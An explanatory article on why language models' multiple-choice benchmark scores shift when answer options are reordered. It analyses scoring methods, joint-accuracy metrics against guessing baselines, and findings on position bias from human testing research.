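# Option order and question order in multiple-choice tests of AI models: what research on human testing predicts

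## Multiple-choice tests and how language models take them

In a multiple-choice test, the test taker must pick the correct answer to each question from a short list. The format spread in the middle of the twentieth century, when machines took over the marking. Developers of large language models adopted it for a similar reason, since a program can mark thousands of answers without anyone having to judge what counts as right. A large language model takes some text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and writes by choosing one token after another. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that many developers run on their models to compare scores.

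*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, describes multiple choice as the most common type of benchmark for base models, which can continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The format has become somewhat less common for finished models. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the ten-option benchmark MMLU-Pro from its main index in January 2026 and the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA Diamond in September, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, though it still runs GPQA Diamond on new releases.

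A test-taker who knows the answer to a question should choose it wherever it appears in the list. But when an evaluator reorders the options, many language models change some of their answers, and some reported scores fall. Researchers on human testing have studied option position and question order since the 1940s, and their findings offer one possible explanation for this behavior.

### The parts of a question

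Gu and colleagues illustrate the format with a question from ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The question is which material Earth's core mainly consists of, and the possible answers are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The question text is called the stem, and the four answers are the options. The three wrong options are distractors, and the correct one, iron, is the key. Its place in the list, here second, is the key position.

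Reordering the options moves the texts and leaves the letters where they were:

| Letter | Published order | One reordering |
|---|---|---|
| A | basalt | magma |
| B | iron (key) | quartz |
| C | magma | basalt |
| D | quartz | iron (key) |

A test taker who knows the answer picks B in the first version and D in the second. One who picks B both times has switched from iron to quartz. To find out whether an answer changed, evaluators therefore have to compare the text of the chosen options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, do this by mapping each chosen letter back to the option it labelled. Reordering options is also different from relabelling them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, swapped the first two options and kept the correct answer in fourth place. They stress that they moved the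 contents of the options rather than just renumbering them.

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Moving an option changes both its letter and its position, so an ordinary reordering cannot show whether a model favors the letter D or the last position. Some options also cannot be moved freely. "All of the above" makes little sense at the top of a list, and "both A and B" can change from true to false when different options take those letters. Hanna and Feng sampled 1,140 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and found 78 with an option that refers to other options.

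### How evaluators read a model's answer

A student marks a box. A language model produces probabilities or text, and the evaluator has to turn these into a choice.

The method closest to a printed exam puts the question and the lettered options into the prompt (the text that the model receives), ends with the word "Answer:" and looks at the next token. The evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the highest:

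choice = the letter L with the largest P(L | question and listed options)

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) calls this lettered scoring. It needs a single pass through the model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes the letter as a proxy for the answer it labels.

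Letter probabilities at the first token can be a misleading proxy for a model's answer, and *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. The model may be about to begin with a full sentence, such as "I believe the answer is A", so the probabilities describe a reply it would not have written. Or the first token may be a valid letter that isn't meant as an answer, as when "A" is the article at the start of a sentence. Studies also differ in how they handle the space before the letter. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), some treat it as a separate token, while others join it to the letter.

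Cloze scoring dispenses with letters. The prompt contains the question and "Answer:", with no list after it. The evaluator appends "basalt" and records how probable the model finds that continuation, then starts afresh with "iron", and so on through the options. For an option made of several tokens, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

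score(option) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the option)

Gu and colleagues trace this method to the evaluation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3's developers got much better performance with this method than with lettered lists. A base model has learned to continue text, but it must first work out the convention of picking a letter from a list.

Every additional token lowers the raw sum, so short options have an advantage. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares two remedies. One divides the score by the number of characters in the option. The other subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question, which removes the advantage of words that are common in any context. Cloze scoring also takes a lot of compute, since four options require four passes through the model, or eight with the second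 remedy. It cannot properly handle "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't contain the options that phrase refers to.

Abbas and colleagues point out that option order cannot matter under cloze scoring, because the model never receives the other options.

In the third method, the model writes a reply and the evaluator extracts its choice. Artificial Analysis lists the options as A) to D) and asks for a last line that reads "Answer:" followed by a letter. The model may reason at length before that line. A program then searches the reply for this pattern and, if it finds none, tries looser ones, such as "answer is B" or a lone letter at the end. It always takes the last match, so a model that corrects itself is scored on its final answer. Other evaluators use a second language model to identify the choice.

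Evaluators can often score closed models only by their written answers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher mathematics, ranked the options by likelihood for models with downloadable weights, but used written answers for closed models because their probabilities were unavailable. A difference in score between an open and a closed model may therefore partly reflect how their answers were read.

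Several variants fall between these methods. Qian and colleagues include a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores their full texts. Hanna and Feng test a two-stage procedure in which the model answers in its own words with the options hidden, and a language model then matches that answer to one of them. They also present one option at a time and ask the model to score it from 0 to 100. The implications for option order depend on whether a list appears and, if so, where.

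| Way of reading the answer | Does the model receive a list of options? | Can option order matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered scoring | Yes, with letters | Yes |
| Written answer | Yes, with letters | Yes |
| Hybrid | Yes, without letters | Yes, through place alone |
| Options hidden, then matched by a language model | Only at the matching step | Only through the matching |
| Cloze scoring | No | No |
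| One option at a time | No | No |

People taking a multiple-choice exam always see the list of options. Research on human testing can therefore apply only to the rows of the table in which a list appears, and most directly to lettered scoring and written answers.

### Option order and question order

Option order is the order of the answers within a question, and question order is the order of the questions within a test. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure abilities, call a question an item, so "item order" in their writing means question order.

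Examiners vary option order and question order to stop candidates from copying. Hohensinn and Baghaei (2017), in *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?*, analysed the Iranian entrance test for master's programmes in English studies, which gave candidates 60 minutes for 60 four-option questions. The examiners randomly gave each candidate one of four booklets that differed only in option order. Because all candidates saw the same questions in the same order, a difference between booklets cannot come from question order.

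Question order could affect a person's answers in many ways. At question 50, a person is more tired than at question 5 and has less time left. Hard early questions may have shaken their confidence, or an earlier question may have contained a hint. In most benchmarks, a model carries nothing over from earlier questions, because the evaluator puts each question into a fresh prompt and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same throughout the test. The prompt for question 50 does not include question 49 or the model's answer to it, so shuffling the questions leaves every prompt unchanged.

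Many evaluators place a few solved examples before each question to show the model the expected kind of answer. Gu and colleagues' standard prescribes five examples for each benchmark, chosen so that the correct letters vary. These examples precede the question much as earlier questions do on an exam, but they are the same five every time, and the evaluator supplies the answers. Question order can influence a model only when the evaluator puts several test questions, or the model's earlier answers, into one prompt.

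A model retains nothing between fresh prompts, so an evaluator can also give it the same question in all 24 option orders and see whether its answer changes. This is hard to do with people. A student who sees the Earth's core question a second time is likely to remember it, so human studies usually give different option orders to different groups and compare the groups' results. A small difference between two groups does not show how many individual students would have changed their answers.

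### Difficulty, discrimination and the Rasch model

Psychometricians describe a question mainly by its difficulty and its discrimination. In the simplest version, difficulty is the share of test takers who answer correctly, so a lower share means a harder question. Discrimination is how well the question separates stronger from weaker test takers. The usual measure is the point-biserial correlation between success on the question (1 or 0) and the score on the whole test. If weak and strong test takers succeed equally often, the correlation is near zero and the question doesn't help rank them. A negative correlation means that weaker test takers do better, which often indicates a mistake in the answer key.

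The share of correct answers has a drawback as a measure of difficulty, because it also depends on who sat the test. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates the two influences. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on a common scale, and makes the probability of a correct answer depend only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

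When a test taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The unit of the scale is the logit, which *The Length of a Logit* defines as the distance that multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.718. A test taker whose ability is one logit above a question's difficulty has odds of about 2.718 to 1, a probability of about 73%. At two logits above, the probability is about 88%.

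The scale is useful because it expresses the effect of option order in the same unit as difficulty. Hohensinn and Baghaei treat one question with its key in two different positions as two "virtual items". They model the difficulty of each item as the sum of one part for the question and one part for the key's position. If position made no difference, the second part would be the same for every position.

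A small shift in logits changes the probability by roughly the shift multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve, which equals P × (1 − P). The slope is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, so a shift of 0.1 logits moves the probability by at most about 2.5 percentage points. At 90% the slope is only 0.09, and the same shift moves the probability by less than one point. Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill show the effect of a larger shift in their textbook chapter *Logistic regression*, where adding 0.4 logits raises a probability of 50% to 60%, but one of 90% only to 93%.

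This compression matters when comparing weak and strong test takers. A fall from 95% to 94% is a shift of about 0.2 logits, roughly five times the shift from 50% to 49%. Two models that lose the same number of points after a reordering may therefore have shifted by very different amounts on the logit scale.

The Rasch model simplifies by assuming that all questions discriminate equally well and by leaving out guessing. Under its formula, a very weak candidate's chance of success approaches zero, whereas blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. More elaborate models add a slope for each question and a minimum probability of success. With a minimum of 25%, a shift of 0.1 logits changes the probability of success by at most about 1.9 percentage points instead of 2.5. The probability also needs a different interpretation when the evaluator always takes a language model's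 most probable letter. The same prompt then yields the same answer each time, apart from small numerical variations, so P describes the share of similar questions, or of option orders, that the language model gets right.

### Four explanations for a lower score

When a model scores lower on a reordered benchmark, part of the drop may come from the scoring method, because some evaluators credit a question only if the model answers it correctly in two different orders. The model may also be uncertain, like a student who has narrowed the choice to two options, so that a slight preference for one position decides the answer. It may tend to choose certain letters regardless of the options they label. Or its training data may have included the benchmark in its published order, and the model may have memorised letters that are wrong after the reordering.

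## How much of the score drop comes from the way it is scored

*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) made the drop widely known. The study tested ten open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, most near the top of a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Each model answered MMLU's roughly 14,000 four-option questions three times. The first run used the published option order. Each of the other two used one of the 24 possible orders, drawn at random for every question. Five solved examples preceded each question.

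They then compared two numbers. One was ordinary accuracy on the published version. The other was a new metric, which credits a question only if the model answers it correctly in both the published version and a shuffled one. For N questions and M shuffled versions (here two), the formula is

metric = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ V₀ᵢ × Vⱼᵢ

V₀ᵢ is 1 if the model gets question i right in the published order and 0 if it doesn't, and Vⱼᵢ is the same for shuffled version j. If a model picks iron in the published version of the Earth's core question but in only one of the two shuffled versions, it earns half a point. The metric is a form of joint accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right under both of two option orders.

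All ten models scored lower on this metric than on ordinary accuracy. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B from 70.4% to 60.9%, and the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-7B from 51.7% to 38.0%. Gupta and colleagues concluded that shuffling lowers MMLU accuracy for every model.

However, joint accuracy can equal ordinary accuracy but never exceed it, because it multiplies each question's scores, which are either 0 or 1. Even a model that did better on the shuffled versions than on the published one would have shown a drop, unless it again got right every question it had got right the first time.

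The metric is meant to remove lucky guesses, since a guesser is much less likely to be right twice than once. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, recommend a related measure, "consistent accuracy". They put each question in three further forms, with shuffled options, with new labels, and as true-or-false statements. Both measures are reasonable ways to discount luck, but a score that discounts luck will be lower than one that includes it. We can infer little about option order from the difference until we know how large it would be for a model that simply guesses.

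### Why joint accuracy is lower than average accuracy

Suppose an evaluator gives a model each four-option question in all 24 possible option orders. For each question, let p be the share of orders in which the model answers correctly. If it answers correctly in 18 of the 24, p is 0.75. Average accuracy over option orders is the mean of p across all the questions.

Now suppose that the published order is not special, so that it behaves like any other order drawn at random. The probability that the model is right in the published order is p, the probability that it is right in an independently drawn shuffle is also p, and the probability that it is right in both is p². Over the whole benchmark,

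average accuracy = mean of p

joint accuracy = mean of p²

drop = mean of p − p² = mean of p(1 − p)

A question adds nothing to the drop if the model always gets it right (p = 1) or always gets it wrong (p = 0). It adds the most, a quarter of a point, when the model gets it right in half of the orders (p = 0.5). The drop therefore measures how often a correct answer depends on the order. The derivation assumes that shuffling leaves average accuracy unchanged, so the drop doesn't measure whether shuffling makes the model worse.

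For example, a model might take a test of 100 four-option questions, know 60 of the answers and guess blindly at the other 40. It would guess about 10 of those correctly and score 70%. After a shuffle it would again guess about 10 correctly, mostly different ones, and still score 70%. It would guess correctly both times on only about 40/16 = 2.5 questions, so its joint accuracy would be 62.5%. A table that puts 70% beside 62.5% appears to show a loss of 7.5 points, although the model scored the same on both versions.

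The size of the drop also depends on how much p varies across questions, because the mean of p² equals the square of the average accuracy plus the variance of p. A model with an average accuracy of 70% has a joint accuracy of 70% if it is always right on 70 questions in 100 and always wrong on the rest, but 49% if p is 0.7 on every question.

### How large a drop guessing would produce

Examiners have a classical correction for guessing that fills in this missing baseline. It assumes that a test taker knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among K options on the others. The expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/K, which rearranges to

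k = (s − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Under two independent orders, the test taker gets all of the known questions right twice, and 1 in K² of the guessed ones:

joint accuracy = k + (1 − k)/K²

Substituting the first formula into the second gives an expected drop of (1 − s)/K, which is a quarter of the error rate when there are four options. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 19.7% of MMLU wrong, so guessing alone would lower its score by about 4.9 points, compared with a measured drop of 5.0.

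Gupta and colleagues did not make this comparison, but it can be made using only their published scores. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy expected from guessing | Share of the drop expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 99% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9 | 72.4 | 73.6 | 81% |
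| Yi-34B | 75.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 75% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 70.6 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 74% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.4 | 60.9 | 63.0 | 78% |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.3 | 46.5 | 49.1 | 79% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 76% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 88% |

About three quarters or more of each drop needs no loss of average accuracy. The largest remainder is Falcon's, at 3.6 points.

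The same rule accounts for much of the pattern across models and subjects. Gupta and colleagues found that smaller models generally fell further, and that all models struggled most with problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics. Error rates are higher in both cases, so the models guess more. On the problem-solving subjects, Gemma's ordinary accuracy was 38.9% and its joint accuracy was 22.2%, while guessing alone would lower it to 23.6%. The study also reports each drop as a percentage of the original score, which makes the drops of weak models look larger, so Gemma's 16.7-point drop becomes 42.9%.

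The scoring may also account for the most dramatic result, Mistral-7B-Instruct's fall from 31.4% to 7.1% on MMLU's questions about moral scenarios, a decrease of 77%. If the model's choices had nothing to do with the content of the options, it would be right on a quarter of the shuffled questions, whatever its score on the published ones, and its joint accuracy would be about 31.4% × 0.25 = 7.9%. The model probably had almost no usable knowledge of these questions.

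One difference between models remains after the correction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score dropped exactly as much as a guesser's would. The scores of Llama-2-70B and both versions of Mixtral, which were all more accurate, dropped 2 to 3 points more than a guesser's would. Gupta and colleagues also singled out the Llama-3 models as the most robust.

Discounting luck may not require a second run. From the published version alone, the classical correction for guessing estimates the share of answers not due to luck at 60.5% for Mixtral-8x7B and 39.6% for Falcon, close to their joint accuracies of 60.9% and 39.8%. The choice of metric also has little effect on the leaderboard. Among the ten models, only the two versions of Mixtral change places, and they are 0.2 points apart in both rankings.

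### Fixed letters, partial knowledge and firm mistakes

A model with a strong letter prior (a tendency to answer with a certain letter whatever option it labels) might answer A whenever it doesn't know. In the published order, it is then right when the correct option comes first, which happens on about a quarter of questions. An independent shuffle also puts the correct option first a quarter of the time, so the model is right both times on about 1 question in 16, the same as if it guessed at random. A drop in joint accuracy is therefore not evidence for a letter prior over random guessing, or the reverse.

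This equality depends on how the evaluator shuffles. Some evaluators move every option to a new position. A model that always guesses A then can't guess the same question correctly in both orders, so its expected drop rises from a quarter to a third of its error rate. The expected drop for a model that guesses at random stays at a quarter.

The correction also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all four options, but test takers can often rule out some options. If a model has narrowed the choice to two and the order decides between them, p is 1/2. The question then lowers joint accuracy by a quarter of a point and adds only half a point of errors, so the drop is half the error rate instead of a quarter. If the model can rule out only one option, the drop is a third of the error rate.

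The ten models' drops range from 25% to 34% of their error rates, so on average they behaved like test takers guessing among three or four options. A model that knew 55% of the answers, had narrowed 17% of the questions to two options and guessed blindly at the remaining 28% would match both of Mixtral-8x7B's scores to within about a tenth of a point. Partial knowledge can therefore account for the remainder without any fall in average accuracy. Other mixtures would fit equally well, so this match doesn't show what Mixtral knew.

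Firm mistakes have the opposite effect. A model that has wrongly learned that Earth's core consists of basalt will choose basalt in every order. The question raises the model's error rate but adds nothing to the drop, while the correction treats the error as an unlucky guess and predicts too large a drop. Partial knowledge and firm mistakes may partly cancel out, so the perfect match for Llama-3-8B-Instruct could be a coincidence. A real loss of accuracy on the shuffled versions would also enlarge the drop, and joint accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from partial knowledge.

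### Whether average accuracy falls as well

A direct test is to score the published and shuffled versions separately and compare the two averages. Gupta and colleagues plot the distribution of individual subject scores for all three versions and mark the median, but their tables contain only accuracy on the published version and the joint metric. Several other studies give both averages.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) on 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options barely changed their average scores. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%. Two small models trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 went from 56.7% to 57.5% and from 63.2% to 63.1%.

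Ku also counted the questions that each model got right only in the original order. There were 150 for the first small model and 130 for the second. Subtracting these from the original scores gives joint accuracies of 42.2% and 50.6%. Under Gupta and colleagues' metric, the two models would have appeared to lose 14.5 and 12.5 points, although each model's average changed by less than one point. GPT-5 would have lost only 0.3 points, because it got three questions right in the original order alone.

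Some of that instability comes from random sampling rather than option order. These models choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. When Ku asked each question five times, the small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of the questions. Their joint accuracy would have been well below their average accuracy even if the options had stayed in the same order. Lettered scoring largely avoids this sampling problem.

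Two other comparisons agree with Ku's, with one exception. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) reports that shuffling slightly raised the average over six medical datasets, from 66.70% to 67.02% for DeepSeek V3 and from 47.11% to 47.75% for a second model. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models on all of MMLU and reports F1, which combines precision and recall and is usually close to accuracy when the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

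| Model and prompt | Published order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini, five examples | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The exception is the three-point fall of GPT-4o mini without examples. A shuffle changes the average score slightly by chance, because some questions get a favourable order and others an unfavourable one. If the evaluator draws an order independently for each question, the standard deviation of the average is √(mean of p(1 − p) / N). Since p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, this is at most 0.42 points for MMLU's 14,042 questions, and at most 0.6 points for the difference between two versions. Three points is about five times that, so the published order probably was easier for GPT-4o mini, at least with that prompt. One possible reason is that MMLU lists most of its options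 in a logical order, such as ascending numbers.

The same formula helps interpret larger swings. *SCORE* (2025), a set of robustness tests, found that accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 4% to 13.5% with the order of the options. The Llama-3.1 model with 405 billion weights scored 70.5% under one arrangement and 75% under another, while the model with 70 billion weights scored 69.5% and 63%. Shuffling the options independently for each of thousands of questions would hardly ever produce such differences, because the effects average out. Differences this large require an arrangement that pushes many questions in the same direction, such as one that puts every correct answer in the same position.

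### Best-to-worst gaps and changes in rank

Other reported figures are much larger than Gupta and colleagues', but they measure different quantities. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT on five sets of questions with three to five options. For each question, they used the known correct answer to look for one option order that would make the model answer correctly and another that would make it fail. The best-to-worst gap is the difference between the two resulting scores.

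The original paper reports a gap of approximately 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst option orders. The smallest gap is for GPT-4 on a set of logical deduction problems, where its accuracy was 92.3% in the original order, 84.2% in the worst orders and 97.3% in the best. The largest is for InstructGPT on the same problems, with 24.6% at worst and 98.7% at best. When the prompt included one solved example, InstructGPT's gap on logical deduction was even larger, at 81 points (16% to 97%). Later papers quote the result in different ways. For example, *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) cites deviations of up to 30% in either direction for GPT-4. This corresponds to GPT-4's results in abstract algebra, where it scored 57% originally, 27% at worst and 80% at best, a gap of 53 points.

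If an evaluator tries every order, the best score is the share of questions with p above 0, and the worst is the share with p equal to 1. The gap between them is the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. A question that the model misses in one order out of 24 counts as much as one that it misses in 12. Blind guessing therefore produces a very large gap, because almost every guessed question will come out right in some order and wrong in another. GPT-4 scored 57% in abstract algebra. By the classical correction, a model with that score would guess at 57% of the questions, which is close to the measured gap of 53 points. An ordinary shuffle would not produce either extreme, because arranging the options that way requires knowing the key and how the model responds to each order. The gap measures how many answers an adversary could change, and is a very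 poor guide to how much a score will change when someone shuffles a benchmark once.

Alzahrani and colleagues studied the ranking of models on a leaderboard. Their best-known finding is that small changes to MMLU can move a model by up to eight places among eleven, but those changes included replacing the letters with rare symbols, putting every correct answer in the same position, and switching to cloze scoring. They tested a plain shuffle on only three subjects, college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts, after editing them by hand so that no option depended on its position.

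Five of the eleven models changed rank after this shuffle. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, and Llama-2-13B-chat rose from ninth to fifth. Seven models lost accuracy and four gained, with changes ranging from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 6.0. The mean change was a loss of 1.9 points.

Alzahrani and colleagues measure the agreement between the two rankings on a scale from 0 (reversed) to 1 (identical), and report 0.564, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from two unrelated rankings. But agreement appears much closer from the ranks in their table, where 45 of the 55 pairs of models keep their order. By their definition, that gives about 0.82.

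Chance could account for much of the remaining movement. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, and models that get fewer than half of them right are guessing at many. If they guess as the classical correction assumes, the difference between a model's scores under two orders has a standard deviation of about 3 points. After the shuffle, less than 5 points separated the fourth model from the ninth, so a typical chance difference was enough to move a model several places. Yi-6B's loss of 8.3 points is harder to attribute to chance.

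## How the position of the correct option affects people

In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019), Maya Bar-Hillel recalls that her student Yigal Attali, who worked at Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation, had a hunch that people who don't know the answer tend to pick options near the middle of the list. The classical correction for guessing assumes they are equally likely to pick any option.

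In *Guess Where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) confirmed with experiments and real exam data that people favor the middle positions when they guess. On an isolated question, people prefer the middle positions to the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. The preference is much weaker over a whole exam, where people spread their answers more evenly. In a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers fall on the two middle positions, compared with the 50% expected if guessers had no preference. Attali and Bar-Hillel count only wrong answers because the test maker, rather than the test taker, decides the position of the right answer.

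*Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) reports that people who write questions also favor the middle, putting the correct option in a central position up to three or four times as often as at an end, with little or no awareness of doing so. Professional test makers usually balance the positions of correct options afterwards, so only a slight middle bias remains in the tests candidates take.

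Bar-Hillel explains both habits by comparing a test question to a game of hide-and-seek. The ends of a list are conspicuous, so they seem like poor hiding places. Another of her students, Eran Dayan, found the opposite pattern with restaurant menus, where nobody is hiding anything. Diners chose a dish slightly more often when it was listed first or last than in the middle. Some students also learn position habits from coaching. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, a study of veterinary exams, mentions the advice to choose option C and avoid option E when unsure.

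### How guessing makes some questions easier

In the exams that Attali and Bar-Hillel analysed, questions were easier when the correct option was in the middle than when it was at an end. They also distinguished less well between stronger and weaker test takers. A slight preference for middle options among people who guess would produce both results.

Suppose that 27.5% of guesses go to each middle position and 22.5% to each end. With the keys spread evenly, this puts exactly 55% of wrong answers in the middle. If a share k of test takers know the answer and the rest guess, then

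share correct = k + (1 − k) × g

where g is the share of guesses that fall on the key's position. When half the test takers know the answer, 63.75% get the question right with the key in the middle (50% + half of 27.5%) and 61.25% with the key at an end. The question is 2.5 points easier in the middle. When only a fifth know the answer, the difference is 4 points.

| Share who know the answer | Correct, key in the middle | Correct, key at an end | Difference in points | Difference in logits |
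|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.75% | 92.25% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 63.75% | 61.25% | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 42% | 38% | 4 | 0.17 |
| 0% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 5 | 0.27 |

The difference in points is always 5 times the share who guess. It also grows with difficulty on the logit scale, so the compression of scores near 100% doesn't fully explain the pattern. Hohensinn and Baghaei's summary of the Israeli study reports that the advantage of having the correct option in the middle increased with difficulty in its exam data.

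The loss of discrimination follows from the same formula, because weaker test-takers guess more often and so gain more when the key is in a position that guessers favour. If 80% of a strong group and 20% of a weak group know the answer, then with the key at an end, 84.5% of the strong group and 38% of the weak group answer correctly, a gap of 46.5 points. With the key in the middle, the figures are 85.5% and 42%, a gap of 43.5 points.

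The preference for middle options has a larger effect on people who have narrowed the choice to two options. Someone deciding between a middle option and an end option, who leans towards the middle in the same proportion as a blind guesser (27.5 to 22.5), will choose the middle one 55% of the time. Swapping the two options changes this person's chance of success by 10 points, compared with 5 points for a blind guesser.

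However, the preference need not change the average score over a whole test. If the correct option is in each of the four positions equally often, the success rates for guesses of 27.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 22.5% average 25%, the same as with no preference.

### Whether strong distractors explain the middle preference

Wrong answers might also cluster in the middle because the most tempting wrong options are there. Lions, Monsalve and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items*, using data from Chile's national university entrance exam. They analysed almost 319 million answers to 110 tests from 2016 to 2020. Each test had 80 five-option questions, for a total of 8,800.

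A question's strongest distractor, meaning the wrong option that the most candidates chose, was most often at C and least often at E. Distractors that fewer than 5% of candidates chose had exactly the opposite distribution, with most at E and fewest at C. The pattern was similar in language, mathematics, science and history, and in each of the five years. It also appeared in a smaller collection of 421 four- and five-option questions from other countries.

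Lions and colleagues suggest that question writers think of the most plausible wrong answers first and leave the options in that order, so the last distractor is often filler. This explains the weak options at E better than the strong ones at C, since that order should put the strongest distractor nearer the top.

Distractor placement alone could produce the 55%. Suppose that test takers ignore position, that the keys of a four-option test are evenly spread, and that the strongest distractor attracts half of all wrong answers while the other two attract a quarter each. If the strongest distractor is in the middle in half of the questions, 50% of wrong answers fall there. If it is in the middle in 70% of the questions, which would be a strong imbalance, the figure rises to 55%. In the Chilean tests, the strongest distractors were about equally common at A, B and D, so their placement may explain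 only part of the 55%.

If candidates prefer the middle, any distractor placed there will attract more of them and look stronger than it is. Lions and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting a distractor as strongest only if it led the next one by at least five percentage points. They chose this margin because position effects are generally smaller. The pattern remained, so candidates' preferences probably can't explain all of it.

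Distractors can't fully explain position effects either. *Los Efectos Posicionales en Ítems de Opción Múltiple* (Serrano-Blaya and García, 2024), a Spanish study, cites a 1966 experiment in which people chose among meaningless options. They still tended to pick the central ones, although no option was more plausible than another.

Data from American physics courses show how content and position can become entangled. DeVore, Stewart and Stewart (2016), in *Examining the effects of testwiseness in conceptual physics evaluations*, examined the wrong answers of students in an electricity and magnetism course to five-option questions. They sampled the same number of wrong answers for each key position, so that an uneven answer key could not distort the result. When the last option was "none of the above", only 9.3% of wrong answers fell on it. On questions without such an option, and without an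 answer of zero, the distribution was as follows:

| Position | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 20.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% | 18.2% | 14.1% |

If position and distractor strength made no difference, each share would be 20%. Students avoided "none of the above" more than they avoided an ordinary last option, so part of their apparent dislike of the last position is a dislike of that answer. Apart from this effect, students still favoured B and C, but they also favoured the top of the list over the bottom, wrongly choosing A much more often than E. DeVore and colleagues attribute this pattern to two tendencies, one towards the middle and one towards early options. They did not control for distractor strength, so weak options at E could also have contributed.

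### Experiments that move the options of the same question

Giving the same question to different groups in different option orders is more informative than comparing different questions. A question with its correct option at B may differ from one with its correct option at D in many other ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of position.

The Iranian entrance test that Hohensinn and Baghaei analysed comes close to this design. Each of its four booklets went to about 5,400 of the 21,642 candidates. Hohensinn and Baghaei removed questions with missing data and versions that fitted the Rasch model poorly, then estimated how much each position of the correct option added to a question's difficulty, compared with the first position. The last column below converts their estimates into the largest possible change in accuracy.

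| Key position | Added difficulty in logits | 95% interval | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.011 | −0.005 to 0.027 | 0.3 points |
| Third | 0.057 | 0.033 to 0.082 | 1.4 points |
| Fourth | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 | 1.7 points |

These effects are very small. Even if the correct option moved from first to last place in every question, a candidate would lose at most about one question in 60. Hohensinn and Baghaei conclude that test makers using up to four options need not worry much about the position of the correct option, as long as they randomise it.

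In the Iranian data, questions were about 0.06 logits harder when the correct option was third or fourth than when it was first or second. The middle positions were no easier than the ends, as both pairs averaged 0.034 logits. If guessers preferred the middle, as in the guessing example above, we would expect the middle positions to be easier by about 0.11 logits on a question that half the candidates know.

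One limitation is that the model assumes the correct option's position has the same effect on every question. If position mattered mainly on hard questions, the estimates would average a larger effect on those questions with a smaller effect on easy ones. The booklets also changed the positions of the distractors, but the model doesn't account for where the strongest distractor was.

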